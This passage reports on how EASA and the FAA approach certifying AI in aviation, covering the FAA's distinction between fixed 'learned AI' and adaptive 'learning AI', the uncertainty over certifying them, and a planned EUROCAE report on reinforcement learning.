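EASA (2026) announced Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. EASA wrote its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was still moving towards those area-specific requirements.

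In the United States, the FAA's roadmap separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that make it less safe than it was originally. The roadmap suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, considers current certification largely suitable for learned AI but also expects learning AI to need new approaches.

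The FAA is more cautious about existing methods. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), likewise describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policy on 28 September 2026.

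EUROCAE plans a report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Developers can train a controller this way in a simulator and then freeze its weights, so guidance on reinforcement learning would not necessarily cover a network that keeps learning in flight, like the F-15's.
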